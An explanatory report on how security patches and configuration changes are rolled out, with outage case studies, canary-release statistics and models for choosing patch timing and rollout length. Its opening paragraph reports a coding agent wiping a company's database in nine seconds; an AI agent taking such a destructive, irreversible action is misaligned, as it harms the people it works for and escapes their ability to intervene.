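The clearest individual cases are small. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent was not installing a security fix, and the damage stayed within one company. But the case shows how quickly an agent with enough access can do harm, perhaps before anyone could notice and intervene.

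The lack of a known outage caused by an AI-written fix is only mildly reassuring. Companies rarely disclose who or what wrote a faulty line of code, so such an outage could have happened without the public learning of the cause. AI-written fixes have been common for only about a year. The hand reviews of AI patches described earlier are better evidence that few wrong patches would take down a fleet.

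### The cases side by side

The table gives the time each stage took, counting from when the change or its effects first reached customers. A dash means there is no clear figure.

| Outage | Change reached all its targets | First alarm | Change withdrawn | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | – | – | Soon after the fault came to light | PCs repaired one by one |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Up to 78 minutes | – | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines after 10 days |
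| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Over three months before the outage | – | No quick way to withdraw it | 23 hours 50 minutes |

CrowdStrike took about three times as long to withdraw its file as Cloudflare took to reverse its December change, but CrowdStrike's customers took hundreds of times as long to recover. Their recovery was slower because the crashed Windows machines, unlike Cloudflare's failed servers, could not receive instructions. In the earlier formula, this mostly affects *C*, the harm per failed machine. A patch to the kernel, the network software or the startup process can cut a machine off from its own repair, so it should be rolled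 out more slowly at first than a patch to a word processor, even if both are equally likely to be bad.

Alarms came quickly in the cases with a recorded time, because crashes and error pages are easy to see. Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes, since they could look for a single recent change. Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours in November, as their network kept recovering by itself.

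| Outage | What changed | Released in stages? | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Virus definitions | No, unless the customer did it | A test on one PC with Windows XP SP3 |
| CrowdStrike | Detection rules | No | Loading the file on one Windows PC |
| Google Cloud | Quota policy with blank fields | The code was, the policy was not | Running the new code on a blank policy, or sending the policy to one region first |
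| Cloudflare, November | Database permissions, which spoiled a file | The permissions were, the file was not | Checking the file's size before sending it out |
| Cloudflare, December | A test tool switched off | The buffer change was, the switch-off was not | Trying it on one server with the old proxy |
| Microsoft | Update to gateway servers | – | Load tests on servers with more cores |

The last column is easy to fill in with hindsight. Before the outage, Microsoft's engineers had no particular reason to think that more powerful servers would do worse. But four of the six faults, all except Google's and Microsoft's, would very likely have shown up without any special test on the first ordinary machine that received the change. Google's would have shown up in the first region that received the policy.

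### Was the fast route the weak point?

The McAfee and CrowdStrike outages closely fit a common explanation, which is that security companies built a fast route for urgent security content and exempted it from the checks they applied to code. The explanation partly fits Cloudflare, which used its fast routes for bot detection and for emergency settings. It doesn't fit Google, whose policy data had no security purpose, or Microsoft, whose update had been in place since July.

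Companies released code in stages but were less careful with data and settings. Engineers expect code changes to cause crashes, while a new setting or a longer list seems harmless. In the CrowdStrike, Google and December Cloudflare outages, a small change to data or settings triggered a fault in code that had been in place for between two weeks and many years. CrowdStrike and Google had rolled out that code carefully, but the rollouts did not reveal the faults because nothing had yet used the faulty parts.

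This limits what waiting can achieve for ordinary patches. If an operator holds back a patch for a week, other customers will usually find a crash on startup, but they won't find a fault that appears only when somebody sends a blank field or when 14% of the servers are down for maintenance. A one-week soak time would not have caught Google's fault, and a three-month soak time would not have caught Microsoft's.

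Few of these six updates needed to be fast. McAfee was responding to an attack on Windows PCs, and in December Cloudflare was responding to a new flaw, though the step that failed was not part of the protection. The other four changes were routine. CrowdStrike could have spent an hour running the file on its own staff's computers first, and its customers would have been about as safe from attackers. So the outages are a strong argument against sending every update as fast as the most urgent one, but a much weaker argument against hurrying during an attack.

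Fast release systems also help end outages. In December, Cloudflare repaired its whole network in about a minute because the reversal spread as quickly as the faulty change had. Google's off switch took about 15 minutes to reach every region once it was ready. If a company had to release every change over several days, its corrections would take just as long, unless it kept an emergency route for returning to a known good state.

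An emergency route also needs testing. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global killswitches to turn off failing features everywhere at once. In December, a killswitch change broke the network. The engineers had good reason to think the change was safe, since the switch had helped in past incidents, but the code that handled its results had never processed the kind of rule they turned off this time.

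### Attacks that never happened

These cases show how hurried updates fail, but they are poor evidence of how often they fail. Failed updates get recorded because thousands of customers notice them. When a prompt update stops an attack, the attacker moves on, and the defender may never learn that anything happened. Cloudflare enlarged its buffer to prevent break-ins, but nobody has counted how many this prevented in the week of the React flaw.

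A list of famous outages also leaves out the successful updates, which makes every fast release process look reckless. Cloudflare released its bot-detection file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. One bad episode after a year at that pace would be a tiny failure rate per file, even though the episode was terrible. CrowdStrike had released rules for the feature involved in its outage four times that spring without trouble.

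Judging a fast route would require knowing how many attacks it stops that a slightly slower one would miss. Suppose a CrowdStrike-sized failure costs $5 billion and happens once in ten years, or $500 million a year on average. At the $1 million used earlier for a breached server, sending every rule to everybody at once would have to prevent about 500 more breaches a year than spreading the same rules over two hours to offset that cost. That number isn't absurd for a company that protects millions of machines, but it seems high for saving two hours on mostly routine rules.

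Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. When a canary group catches a bad update, the vendor quietly withdraws it and nobody writes a report, so the cases also don't show how often staging works. The SANS reader who avoided McAfee's bad file is a rare example, known only from a website comment. Smaller outages inside a single company are mostly invisible too. The best reports come from cloud providers and security vendors, who have to explain themselves to customers. Hospitals, factories and banks that break their own systems with a patch seldom publish anything, yet their experience is closer to that of a typical operator deciding when to install a fix.

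Breaches go unreported too, and some go unnoticed for a year or more, as the BRICKSTORM backdoor did. The harm from slow patching is therefore probably undercounted more than the harm from fast patching, because an organisation notices when its machines stop working but may never notice that its files were copied.

In Fortune, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, defended the November disruption by comparing it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse. He expects the disruption to ease once companies have worked through the backlog of old flaws. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because attackers use only a small share of flaws, so most fixes can wait for a quiet night.

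## How well does staged deployment catch a bad fix?

A fix that can wait for a quiet night can also go to a few machines first. Testing alone isn't enough because a test lab never quite matches the real machines and their users, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guidance on running reliable services.

### The steps and what each one needs

The operator installs the update on the canaries and leaves the other machines, called the control, on the old version. Some systems are too small to spare a few machines. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes this problem at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. When a program ran as only two copies, adding a canary copy and a fresh copy of the old version sent a quarter of all traffic to the new code. The company now sets each canary's share of traffic directly, so a canary can receive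 much less.

Software or staff then compare the canaries' health with the control's. Suppose 5% of machines receive an update that makes one request in five fail. The service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which Google warns can look like ordinary noise. Separate figures for the canaries and the control make the fault obvious. Google also advises against comparing the canaries with last week's figures, since usage differs between days such as Sunday and Monday.

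*Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool that deploys software to millions of machines at Meta. A health check might fail an update if processor use goes above 90%, or if it is 10% higher on updated machines than on machines running the old version. Other checks cover memory, crashes and errors that users see.

The soak time has to cover at least one full unit of the software's work. If a program takes an hour to encode a video, a ten-minute soak tells engineers little. The period each metric covers also has to fit within the soak. Google gives the example of engineers judging a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, which can lead them to blame the update for errors that happened before it was deployed.

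If the canaries stay healthy, the operator moves to a larger group. A common plan at Meta updates 1% of a service, then 10%, then everything. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft rolls out changes to Azure, its cloud service. Each change goes through a test stage, a canary and a pilot, then to a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the rest in two halves.

If a check fails, the system halts the rollout and starts a rollback. The rollback works only if the old version is still available, the machines can receive it, and it can read the data the new version wrote. When a Meta service moves to a new database, it keeps writing to the old one for a while so engineers can switch back without losing data.

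### How many canaries are enough?

Suppose a fault crashes a share *p* of the machines that install it, at random. The chance that *n* canaries show at least one crash is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of machines the fault crashes | 100 canaries | 1,000 canaries | 3,000 canaries | 10,000 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
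| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

For a 95% chance of seeing a crash, an operator needs about 3/*p* canaries.

The 63% estimate is optimistic because machines also crash for reasons unrelated to the update. Suppose that, on average, two of 1,000 canaries would crash during the soak anyway and the fault adds one more. An operator who sees three crashes can't tell whether the fault caused any of them. If the operator stops the rollout only at six or more crashes, to keep false alarms below 2%, the chance of catching the fault falls to about 8%. Even with 10,000 canaries and a similar false-alarm rate, the chance is only about 50%.

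Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a check has a 5% chance of failing a good update, running it every minute for an hour would give a 95% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. The checks overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5% no matter how often the software checks. They need somewhat more data to do this.

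Software has done much of this comparison for years. In 2018 Netflix and Google released Kayenta, which combines measures such as error rates and memory use into one score for the canary (SiliconANGLE, 2018). CloudKitchens later added a test designed for small samples, which gave useful answers sooner.

Sample size matters less for correlated outages than the table suggests. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 takes down about ten machines in a fleet of 100,000, which is a nuisance. A fault that can take down the whole fleet has a *p* close to 1, so a single canary will show it if it appears straight away. The dangerous faults affect nearly every machine, but only after a delay.

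### How long to watch

When a fault takes time to appear, the formula needs another term. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of the eventual crashes that have happened after a soak of length *t*. The chance of seeing at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *p* × *F*(*t*))^*n*

If a program always crashes after running for a day, *F* is zero at one hour, and so is the chance of catching the fault, whether the operator has ten canaries or a million.

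More canaries can replace a longer soak only when the fault occurs at random times. Suppose an updated machine crashes on average once in 10,000 hours. Then 1,000 canaries watched for ten hours and 10,000 canaries watched for one hour both give a 63% chance of at least one crash, since both add up to 10,000 machine-hours.

Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic failures in Azure appear within an hour of an update. That is good evidence for waiting only briefly between deployment stages, at least when delay leaves machines open to attack. But they also describe an update to Azure's networking software that caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after installation. The update installed a new driver, but the script that should have upgraded the firmware missed one version of the hardware. An operator who monitored the first machines for only an hour would have missed the crashes and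 sent the update to everyone.

A better health measure can sometimes make a longer soak unnecessary. A program that never releases its memory, like the one in the AI patch described earlier, may take three weeks to crash, but its memory use starts climbing immediately. An operator who tracks memory on the canaries has a good chance of seeing this on the first day, unless the leak is too slow to stand out.

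### What operators have measured

Staging can only prevent outages that begin with a change. In thousands of Google outage reports from 2010 to 2017, new software triggered 37% of outages and new configuration another 31%, according to Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that the company's own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. *Incidents*, an older post on a personal blog, attributes only about a third of the harm from incidents to changes. The other two sources count incidents instead of measuring harm, which may explain part of the gap.

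Microsoft has published the most detailed results on catching bad updates. In 2018, Azure had more than 300 rollouts under way each day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several a day, so several updates could have caused a given crash. A system called Gandalf worked out which update was responsible. It counted each crash against the updates already installed on that machine, giving an update installed within the hour before the crash eight times as much weight as one installed more than three days before. Crashes before an update arrived counted in its favour. Gandalf also ruled out an update unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it.

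Gandalf made a decision within about five minutes, using data from the hour before and after each installation. A slower analysis covered 30 days. Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on Azure's machines, and no bad update caused a major outage. It stopped 99.2% of the rollouts it judged suspicious before they reached the main production regions.

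The 99.2% figure shows that alarms came early, but not how many bad updates raised no alarm. Li and colleagues also report that Gandalf caught 99.8% of the faults in updates to Azure's management services, but their counts don't support this. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 faults, or about 95%, which is still very good. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which it didn't miss a fault.

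Grubic and colleagues studied every deployment pipeline at Meta, more than 30,000, over three weeks in 2023. In the table below, the largest services are those that together use 80% of Meta's computing capacity.

| | Ordinary services | Largest services |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments that failed during rollout | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Finished deployments that developers later reversed or patched | 0.92% | 3.14% |
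| Deployments that raised an alarm but that staff allowed to continue | 11.5% | 41.3% |

Of every 1,000 deployments of ordinary services, about 54 failed during the rollout and developers reversed or patched about nine more afterwards. If all 63 were bad, the rollout caught about 86% of them. The same calculation gives 68% for the largest services. These estimates are rough because some rollouts failed due to broken hardware, which inflates the percentages, and developers sometimes reverse a good release for a test, which lowers them.

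The failures came either very early or very late in a rollout. Grubic and colleagues attribute the late ones to faults such as small slowdowns, which show up only when many machines have the update. They recommend updating one whole region partway through, because some problems appear only at that scale.

Staging can be fast. Meta's largest service runs on more than half a million machines and gets a new version every three hours. Employees' traffic goes through the new version first, then 2% of the public's, then the rest. Every minute, software compares the last three minutes of errors with the three minutes before the rollout began, and it pauses the rollout in any region where errors have become clearly worse. By contrast, a Meta program that runs on every machine goes out in 43 phases over more than a week.

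At Meta, one product's canary can also protect thousands of other products from a bug in shared code. When developers report such a bug, a tool finds every program built with that code and cancels its pending release. Developers report only about one such bug a day, but the tool blocks about 14% of all programs waiting to go out.

Newer figures come from smaller companies and are harder to judge. CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter of 2025, though some of those releases were surely fine. The number blocked rose 82% from the previous quarter while canary releases rose only 28%, so the number blocked per canary release rose by about 42%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to better checks, and they say that careful review has so far kept AI-written code from lowering quality.

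Slack cut the hours of customer disruption caused by its changes by 90% between early 2024 and January 2025. It measured from its worst quarter, so some improvement was likely anyway. The steep drop came after Slack introduced automatic rollback, which suggests deciding quickly to reverse a change mattered a lot. Slack aimed to detect and reverse a bad change within ten minutes, before it reached 10% of machines. Slack now stages changes to machine settings too, and uses one of its production groups as a permanent canary, InfoQ (2026) reports.

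### Cloudflare's redesign

Cloudflare already staged its software releases when a settings change took down its network in December 2025. According to its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), new software went to employees' traffic first, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and the system automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. Settings changes skipped all of these stages. The company concluded that its own changes rarely needed to arrive within seconds.

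Google engineers once changed a setting that controls caching, the temporary storage of data for quick reuse. They were fairly sure the change was harmless and sent it everywhere, which disabled YouTube for 13 minutes, according to Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the redesign. It built a system called Snapstone, which packages a settings change, releases it gradually, monitors the servers' health and reverses the change if it worsens. Previously, each team had to build its own way to stage settings changes, so many changes still went out all at once. Snapstone can handle both kinds of change that caused the outages, data files and emergency switches.

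Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep using the last good file when they can't read a new one. If a server has no good file, engineers have decided in advance whether that service should keep running with fewer features or stop. Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers, now runs as several copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach the free customers' copy first. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers, often sending out a new one before the last had finished.

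Cloudflare expects that the faulty bot-detection file from November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is believable, since the file broke servers as soon as they loaded it. But it's a prediction, and the company did not publish how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped. The staged process covers Cloudflare's internal changes only "in most cases", so some can still go everywhere at once.

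### Faults that wait for the right conditions

Each of the faults below could take down many machines. The middle column assumes the operator picks 1,000 canaries at random, updates them at night and watches them for one hour.

| Fault | Chance that the canaries reveal it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine crashes at startup | 100% | One canary |
| Every machine of one model crashes, and the model is 0.5% of the fleet | 99.3% | A canary of each model |
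| Every machine crashes after a day | 0% | A two-day soak or an early warning sign |
| Every machine crashes on January 1 | 0% on any other night | Canaries with their clocks set ahead |
| Servers lock up at peak traffic | 0% | A soak that includes a weekday peak |
| A service overloads once a whole region has the update | 0% | Updating one full region before the others |

The 99.3% depends on the canaries being a random sample, which they rarely are. Vendors tend to start with their own staff, whose computers are often newer and more alike than their customers'. If none of the staff uses the affected model, the chance of catching the fault falls to zero. If the fleet has 50 models, choosing 20 machines of each would certainly catch the fault with the same 1,000 canaries. Li and colleagues report that clashes with older hardware and software were among the most common problems Gandalf caught,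 because Microsoft's engineers had tested on the newest versions.

Early stages can miss a bad fix if the conditions that make it fail exist in only one place. One Azure update passed every early stage and then failed in southern France, where it exposed a fault in another component. Gandalf, Azure's deployment monitoring system, stopped the rollout after three customer subscriptions were affected. Late stages are therefore worth watching as closely as the canary.

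Staged deployment can't catch a fault triggered by a date if the rollout finishes before that date, because every machine reaches it together. Faults that depend on load are easier to catch. Google points out that slowdowns usually appear only under heavy traffic, so an update at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal them. Operators have traditionally patched at night, but they can still test under load by patching the canaries at night and running them through the next day's peak before continuing the rollout. This would probably still have missed the fault in Microsoft's email gateway, which needed heavy traffic and missing capacity at the same time.

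Comparing canaries with a control fails when the two share a system. If a faulty canary overloads a database that every machine uses, the control slows down too and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate. At CloudKitchens, canary results don't show whether a developer deleted a feature by accident or on purpose. In another case there, a new version changed the format of its messages, and the canaries looked healthier than the old machines because only the canaries could read the new format. The company now also tracks whether tasks succeed from start to finish.

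The growth of errors during a rollout can show whether the new version is damaging shared data. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a formula for rollouts in which traffic to the new version grows exponentially:

*U* = *R* × *K* / *C*

*C* is the number of errors so far, *R* is the current number of errors per hour, and *K* is the number of hours in which traffic to the new version grows about 2.7-fold. If *K* is one hour and users have reported 30 errors, a current rate of 30 an hour gives *U* = 1, which means some requests simply fail. A rate of 60 an hour gives *U* = 2, which suggests that one request is corrupting data that a later request reads. Corruption faults like this are hard to reproduce in a test and can get worse quickly, so catching them during the rollout is valuable.

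SRE Weekly's *Issue #496*, summarising a post by the engineer Lorin Hochstein, warns that a very slow rollout can also make a fault harder to detect. Errors that increase gradually over two weeks may look like ordinary growth in traffic. A sudden failure everywhere, like Google Cloud's in June 2025, is much easier to trace.

People can also override a correct warning. Gandalf once stopped an Azure update at the canary stage, but the team responsible was sure the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the pilot stage, and this time the team looked harder and found the fault. Staff understandably get used to dismissing alarms when they are as frequent as those for Meta's largest services. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, keeps its American and European services separate so that a change to one doesn't automatically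 reach the other, and it warns its engineers against making an exception for an urgent fix "just this once".

### When rollback fails

Rollback works only if the broken machine can still receive instructions, which the computers in the CrowdStrike outage could not. With this kind of fault, a large canary group creates more repair work. If each repair takes half an hour, fixing 3,000 machines takes 1,500 hours. Ten canaries are enough to reveal a fault that stops every machine from starting, so an update to the kernel or the startup process should go first to a few machines that are easy to reach. Some devices avoid the problem by keeping the old version on a separate part of the disk and returning to it if the new one won't start.

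Overload can also keep a system down after engineers have removed the original fault, according to Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools. In the Google Cloud outage, for example, the restarted programs overwhelmed a database. Going back to the old version isn't enough in such cases, and staff may have to limit traffic until the system recovers.

The tools for rolling back a bad fix can fail in the same outage. During both 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept engineers from reaching the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. At Meta, the deployment tool updates the program that manages the machines the tool runs on, so each depends on the other. Meta keeps two independent copies of that program at the top of the system so that one can repair the other, and has a separate tool for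 restarting a copy by hand if both fail.

Rolling back a security fix also brings back the vulnerability. By then the fix is public, so an operator who returns 1,000 machines to the old version may expose them to attackers who know what to look for. If the fix only slows the machines down and no mitigation can protect them in the meantime, it may be safer to leave it in place.

### What a canary release tells attackers

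Attackers get a staged security fix at about the same time as the first outside customers. A model can now turn some fixes into exploits within an hour, as in the Firefox experiment, so even a one-day soak can leave customers who are still waiting for the fix exposed to a working exploit.

Stages inside a vendor are much less likely to reveal the flaw to outsiders. A vendor can run a fix on its own test machines and its staff's computers for a day without giving outsiders the new code, if the fix isn't already in a public repository. The vendor still has to weigh the benefit of a day's testing against the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in the meantime. A company like Meta, which runs its services on its own machines, can often stage the whole rollout this way. An open-source project usually can't, because its code is public.

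For an urgent fix, an operator can keep the stages and make the alarms more sensitive. In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of Azure machines against the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. It set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible and accepted more false alarms than usual. Li and colleagues explain that this worked because enough engineers were available to investigate every alarm.

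## How long should a rollout take?

Most operators don't have enough engineers to investigate every alarm, so they have to choose a rollout pace that limits the damage from an undetected fault. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) was an early attempt to calculate when to install a patch.

They compared two risks that move in opposite directions. As a patch ages, other people install it and report problems, so a patch with no complaints becomes easier to trust. Meanwhile attackers share tools for exploiting the flaw, so a breach becomes more likely on any machine that still lacks the patch. Their rule is to patch at the earliest time *t* when

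*pfail*(*t*) × recovery cost ≤ *pbreach*(*t*) × breach cost

Here *pfail*(*t*) is the chance that a patch that still looks good at age *t* is bad, and *pbreach*(*t*) is the chance that an unpatched machine is breached by then.

The estimate of *pfail* comes from 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors patched 112 of these flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or about 18%. The median time until the vendor announced the problem was 17.5 days, but the mean was 64 days and the longest was 500. Three of the 19 replacement patches also had to be replaced. Waiting 17.5 days would have avoided half of the bad patches, but about one in ten of the remaining patches would still have been bad.

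Beattie and colleagues couldn't estimate *pbreach*, the probability of a breach, in the same way. Many victims never report a break-in, and nobody knew how many vulnerable machines there were. In one experiment, some deliberately vulnerable machines survived only a few days on the internet, but a company's own risk depends on how attractive and exposed it is. The team therefore used the patch data instead. Reports of bad patches slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they advised operators who could not estimate their own breach risk to patch at one of those two points.

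### Where the curves cross

Waiting another day is worthwhile if it reduces patch risk by more than it increases breach risk. This depends on how steep the two risk curves are that day, not how high they are. Beattie and colleagues wrote that total risk is lowest where the curves cross, but this is true only for curves of certain shapes.

Suppose recovering from a bad patch costs $10,000 and 18% of patches are bad, so patching immediately costs $1,800 on average. Suppose also that half of the remaining bad patches are discovered every 17.5 days. The table compares a machine that loses an average of $20 a day to breaches with one that loses $100. All the dollar figures are invented.

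| | $20 a day | $100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Day the curves cross | 29 | 11 |
| Expected loss from patching on that day | $1,150 | $2,260 |
| Best day to patch | 32 | 0 |
| Expected loss from patching on the best day | $1,150 | $1,800 |

The crossing rule works almost perfectly on the quiet machine, but on the exposed machine it costs about $460 more than patching immediately. Each day of waiting there adds $100 of breach risk, while the first day removes about $71 of patch risk and each later day removes less.

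The rule goes wrong because breach risk starts near zero on the day the patch comes out, when patch risk is highest. The curves therefore can't cross that day unless attacks have already begun, so almost everybody who follows the rule waits at least a little. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* summarises a 2009 model that avoids this mistake for a vendor choosing a release date. The model adds the losses from attacks to the losses from too little testing, and the best release date is the lowest point of the U-shaped total.

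### Why ten and thirty days no longer apply

The evidence for the two dates was weak even in 2002. The dates come from bends in a graph of only 20 bad patches, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that more data might make the bends disappear. They also counted a patch as bad if the vendor revised it for almost any reason. One Microsoft patch was harmless for four months, until it conflicted with a new Windows service pack, but they counted it as bad for the full six months before Microsoft updated it.

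Both risks also develop much faster now. The 2002 calculation relied on a study of reported break-ins, which found that attacks peaked long after a patch came out. By 2026, a model could turn some published fixes into working exploits within an hour. In 2001, a vendor learned of a bad patch when customers complained, whereas the software that monitors Azure's rollouts assesses them in minutes. In an afternoon, an operator with good monitoring can get most of the benefit that used to take ten days of waiting, but only for faults that appear quickly.

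The 2002 model also assumes an operator patches every machine at once. An operator with 1,000 machines can patch ten today and the rest tomorrow, which the crossing rule doesn't account for.

### Schedules and priorities

Later researchers studied how often an organisation should patch, not how long it should delay a single patch. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release patches and a firm that chooses when to install them. Their combined loss is lowest when the firm installs patches on the vendor's release schedule, but the two schedules may not match if each side chooses for itself. Sharing the costs of patching can align them, but making the vendor liable for damage cannot do so on its own.

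Dey, Lahiri and Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management*, calculated how far apart a firm's rounds of patching should be. Suppose a round costs $10,000, one new patch arrives each day, and each unpatched flaw costs $50 a day on average. Their formula gives the best interval as

√(2 × cost of a round ÷ (patches per day × daily cost per flaw))

which is 20 days here. Because of the square root, the interval shrinks more slowly than the number of patches grows. Microsoft's monthly update contained about eight times as many fixes in October 2026 as a year earlier. If monthly patching was right before, the formula now recommends a round every ten or eleven days. The interval should be longer than that if most of the extra flaws are ones that attackers ignore.

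A firm can also patch whenever the combined severity of the waiting patches passes a limit, instead of on fixed dates. It then reacts faster to a cluster of serious flaws, but each round surprises the people using the machines. With the numbers above, fixed dates are better if the surprise adds more than $1,000 to the cost of a round. Dey and colleagues found that patching when a certain number of patches have piled up, or only when a single very severe flaw appears, never beats the severity limit. They also describe hybrid rules that set both a date and a severity limit. Their model counts the disruption a round causes but not the chance that the patch is faulty.

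What the organisation cares about matters as well. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams (2012), in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, simulated a military organisation, which cares more about keeping secrets than about keeping systems running, and a financial firm, which cares about both equally. When an unscheduled patch cost three times as much as a scheduled one, the best policies led to these longest waits:

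| | Office computers | Network equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Military organisation | 6 days | Half a day |
| Financial firm | 10 days | 3.5 days |

The inputs were chosen after conversations with practitioners, not measured, so the ordering is more credible than the number of days. The result is still a good argument against one deadline for everybody.

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected records of more than 350 attack campaigns by 86 highly skilled groups between 2008 and 2020. They calculated how often campaigns against five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office, would have succeeded against firms with different update habits. A firm that installed every update as soon as it came out would have been open to 22% of the attacks, compared with 58% for a firm that waited a month and 72% for one that waited three months. People often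 quote these results as odds, which were 4.9 times higher for the firm that waited a month and 9.1 times higher for the one that waited three.

These figures are of little use for comparing delays of hours or days, because the records gave only the month of each attack. For the 22% figure, Di Tizio and colleagues assumed that when an update and an attack fell in the same month, the update came first. If the attack came first, the figure for the fastest firm is 58%. They also assumed that a campaign never ends once it starts, which makes attacks look more common than they are.

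They also found that a firm could skip most updates. A firm that updated only when a flaw in its current version was published, and did so a month after publication, installed 44 updates over the 12 years. A firm that installed every version a month after release was about as likely to be breached but installed 357 updates, which gave it 313 more chances to install a bad one.

### A formula for the length of a rollout

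A simple model shows how detection speed affects the best pace. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose an operator patches a fleet evenly over *T* hours, and that if the fix is bad, staff notice and halt the rollout after *d* hours, where *T* is at least *d*. The expected loss is

*H* × *T* / 2 + *q* × *C* × *d* / *T*

*H* is the expected breach loss per hour while the whole fleet is unpatched. The average machine waits half the rollout, which gives the first term. *q* is the chance that the fix is bad, and *C* is the cost of an outage of the whole fleet, whereas in the earlier formula it was the cost for one machine. A bad fix reaches a share *d*/*T* of the machines before the halt, which gives the second term. An operator can estimate *H* from how exposed its machines are and whether attackers are using the flaw, *q* from the vendor's record, and *d* from its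 own past rollouts.

A longer rollout raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2 × *q* × *C* × *d* / *H*)

At that point the two terms are equal, so the rule of Beattie and colleagues happens to be exactly right for these two curves.

Suppose *q* is 2%, *C* is $10 million, *d* is half an hour and *H* is $1,000. The best rollout takes about 14 hours.

| Length of rollout | Expected breach loss | Expected outage loss | Total |
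|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $250 | $200,000 | About $200,000 |
| 4 hours | $2,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 |
| 14 hours | $7,000 | $7,100 | $14,100 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $4,200 | $16,200 |
| 3 days | $36,000 | $1,400 | $37,400 |
| 14 days | $168,000 | $300 | About $168,000 |

The half-hour and two-week rollouts both produce more than ten times the loss of the best one. Near the best length, the loss changes little. A rollout that takes twice or half as long as the best one produces a loss 25% above the minimum. Because the best length depends on the square root of *H*, an operator can misjudge *H* by a factor of four and still stay within that 25%. This tolerance is helpful because *H* is usually the hardest input to estimate.

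If staff notice trouble four times as fast, in seven and a half minutes, the best rollout takes seven hours instead of 14, and the expected loss halves to about $7,100. The loss falls because a bad fix reaches fewer machines and the operator can safely move faster, which shortens the exposure to attackers.

The best pace also depends heavily on whether anybody is attacking. Suppose the $1,000 an hour applies to a flaw that attackers are known to be using. A typical flaw has a 0.74% chance of being weaponised, based on the Qualys figures, so its *H* would be only $7.40. The best rollout then takes almost seven days, compared with 14 hours for the flaw under attack, and the expected loss is about $1,200.

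If attacks are heavy enough, the operator should update everything at once. The outage loss can't exceed *q* × *C*, or $200,000 here. Once *H* passes $200,000 an hour, even the best staged rollout costs more than updating everything at once. The server in the earlier example, with a 3% daily chance of a million-dollar breach, loses an average of $1,250 an hour, so 160 such servers under attack would reach that threshold.

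At that threshold the best staged rollout takes one hour, which is twice the detection time. So in this model a staged rollout that takes less than twice the detection time is never the best choice, because it leaves machines exposed for longer than an immediate one would and does too little to limit the damage from a bad fix.

### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the model has a flaw, because it assumes that every bad fix causes visible trouble within half an hour. If that were true, an operator who had seen no trouble by then could safely update all the other machines at once. Sending the fix to 1% of machines, watching for half an hour and then updating the rest would cost about $500 in breaches and $2,000 in outages, less than a fifth of the cost of the even 14-hour rollout.

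But any bad fix the canaries miss then reaches the whole fleet. With these numbers, the canary plan is better than the even rollout only if the canaries catch at least 94% of bad fixes. Meta's full staged rollout seems to have caught roughly 86% of the bad releases of ordinary services, so updating the whole fleet right after a canary would be a poor choice there. A sensible operator would start with a small canary and then speed up the rollout as confidence grows.

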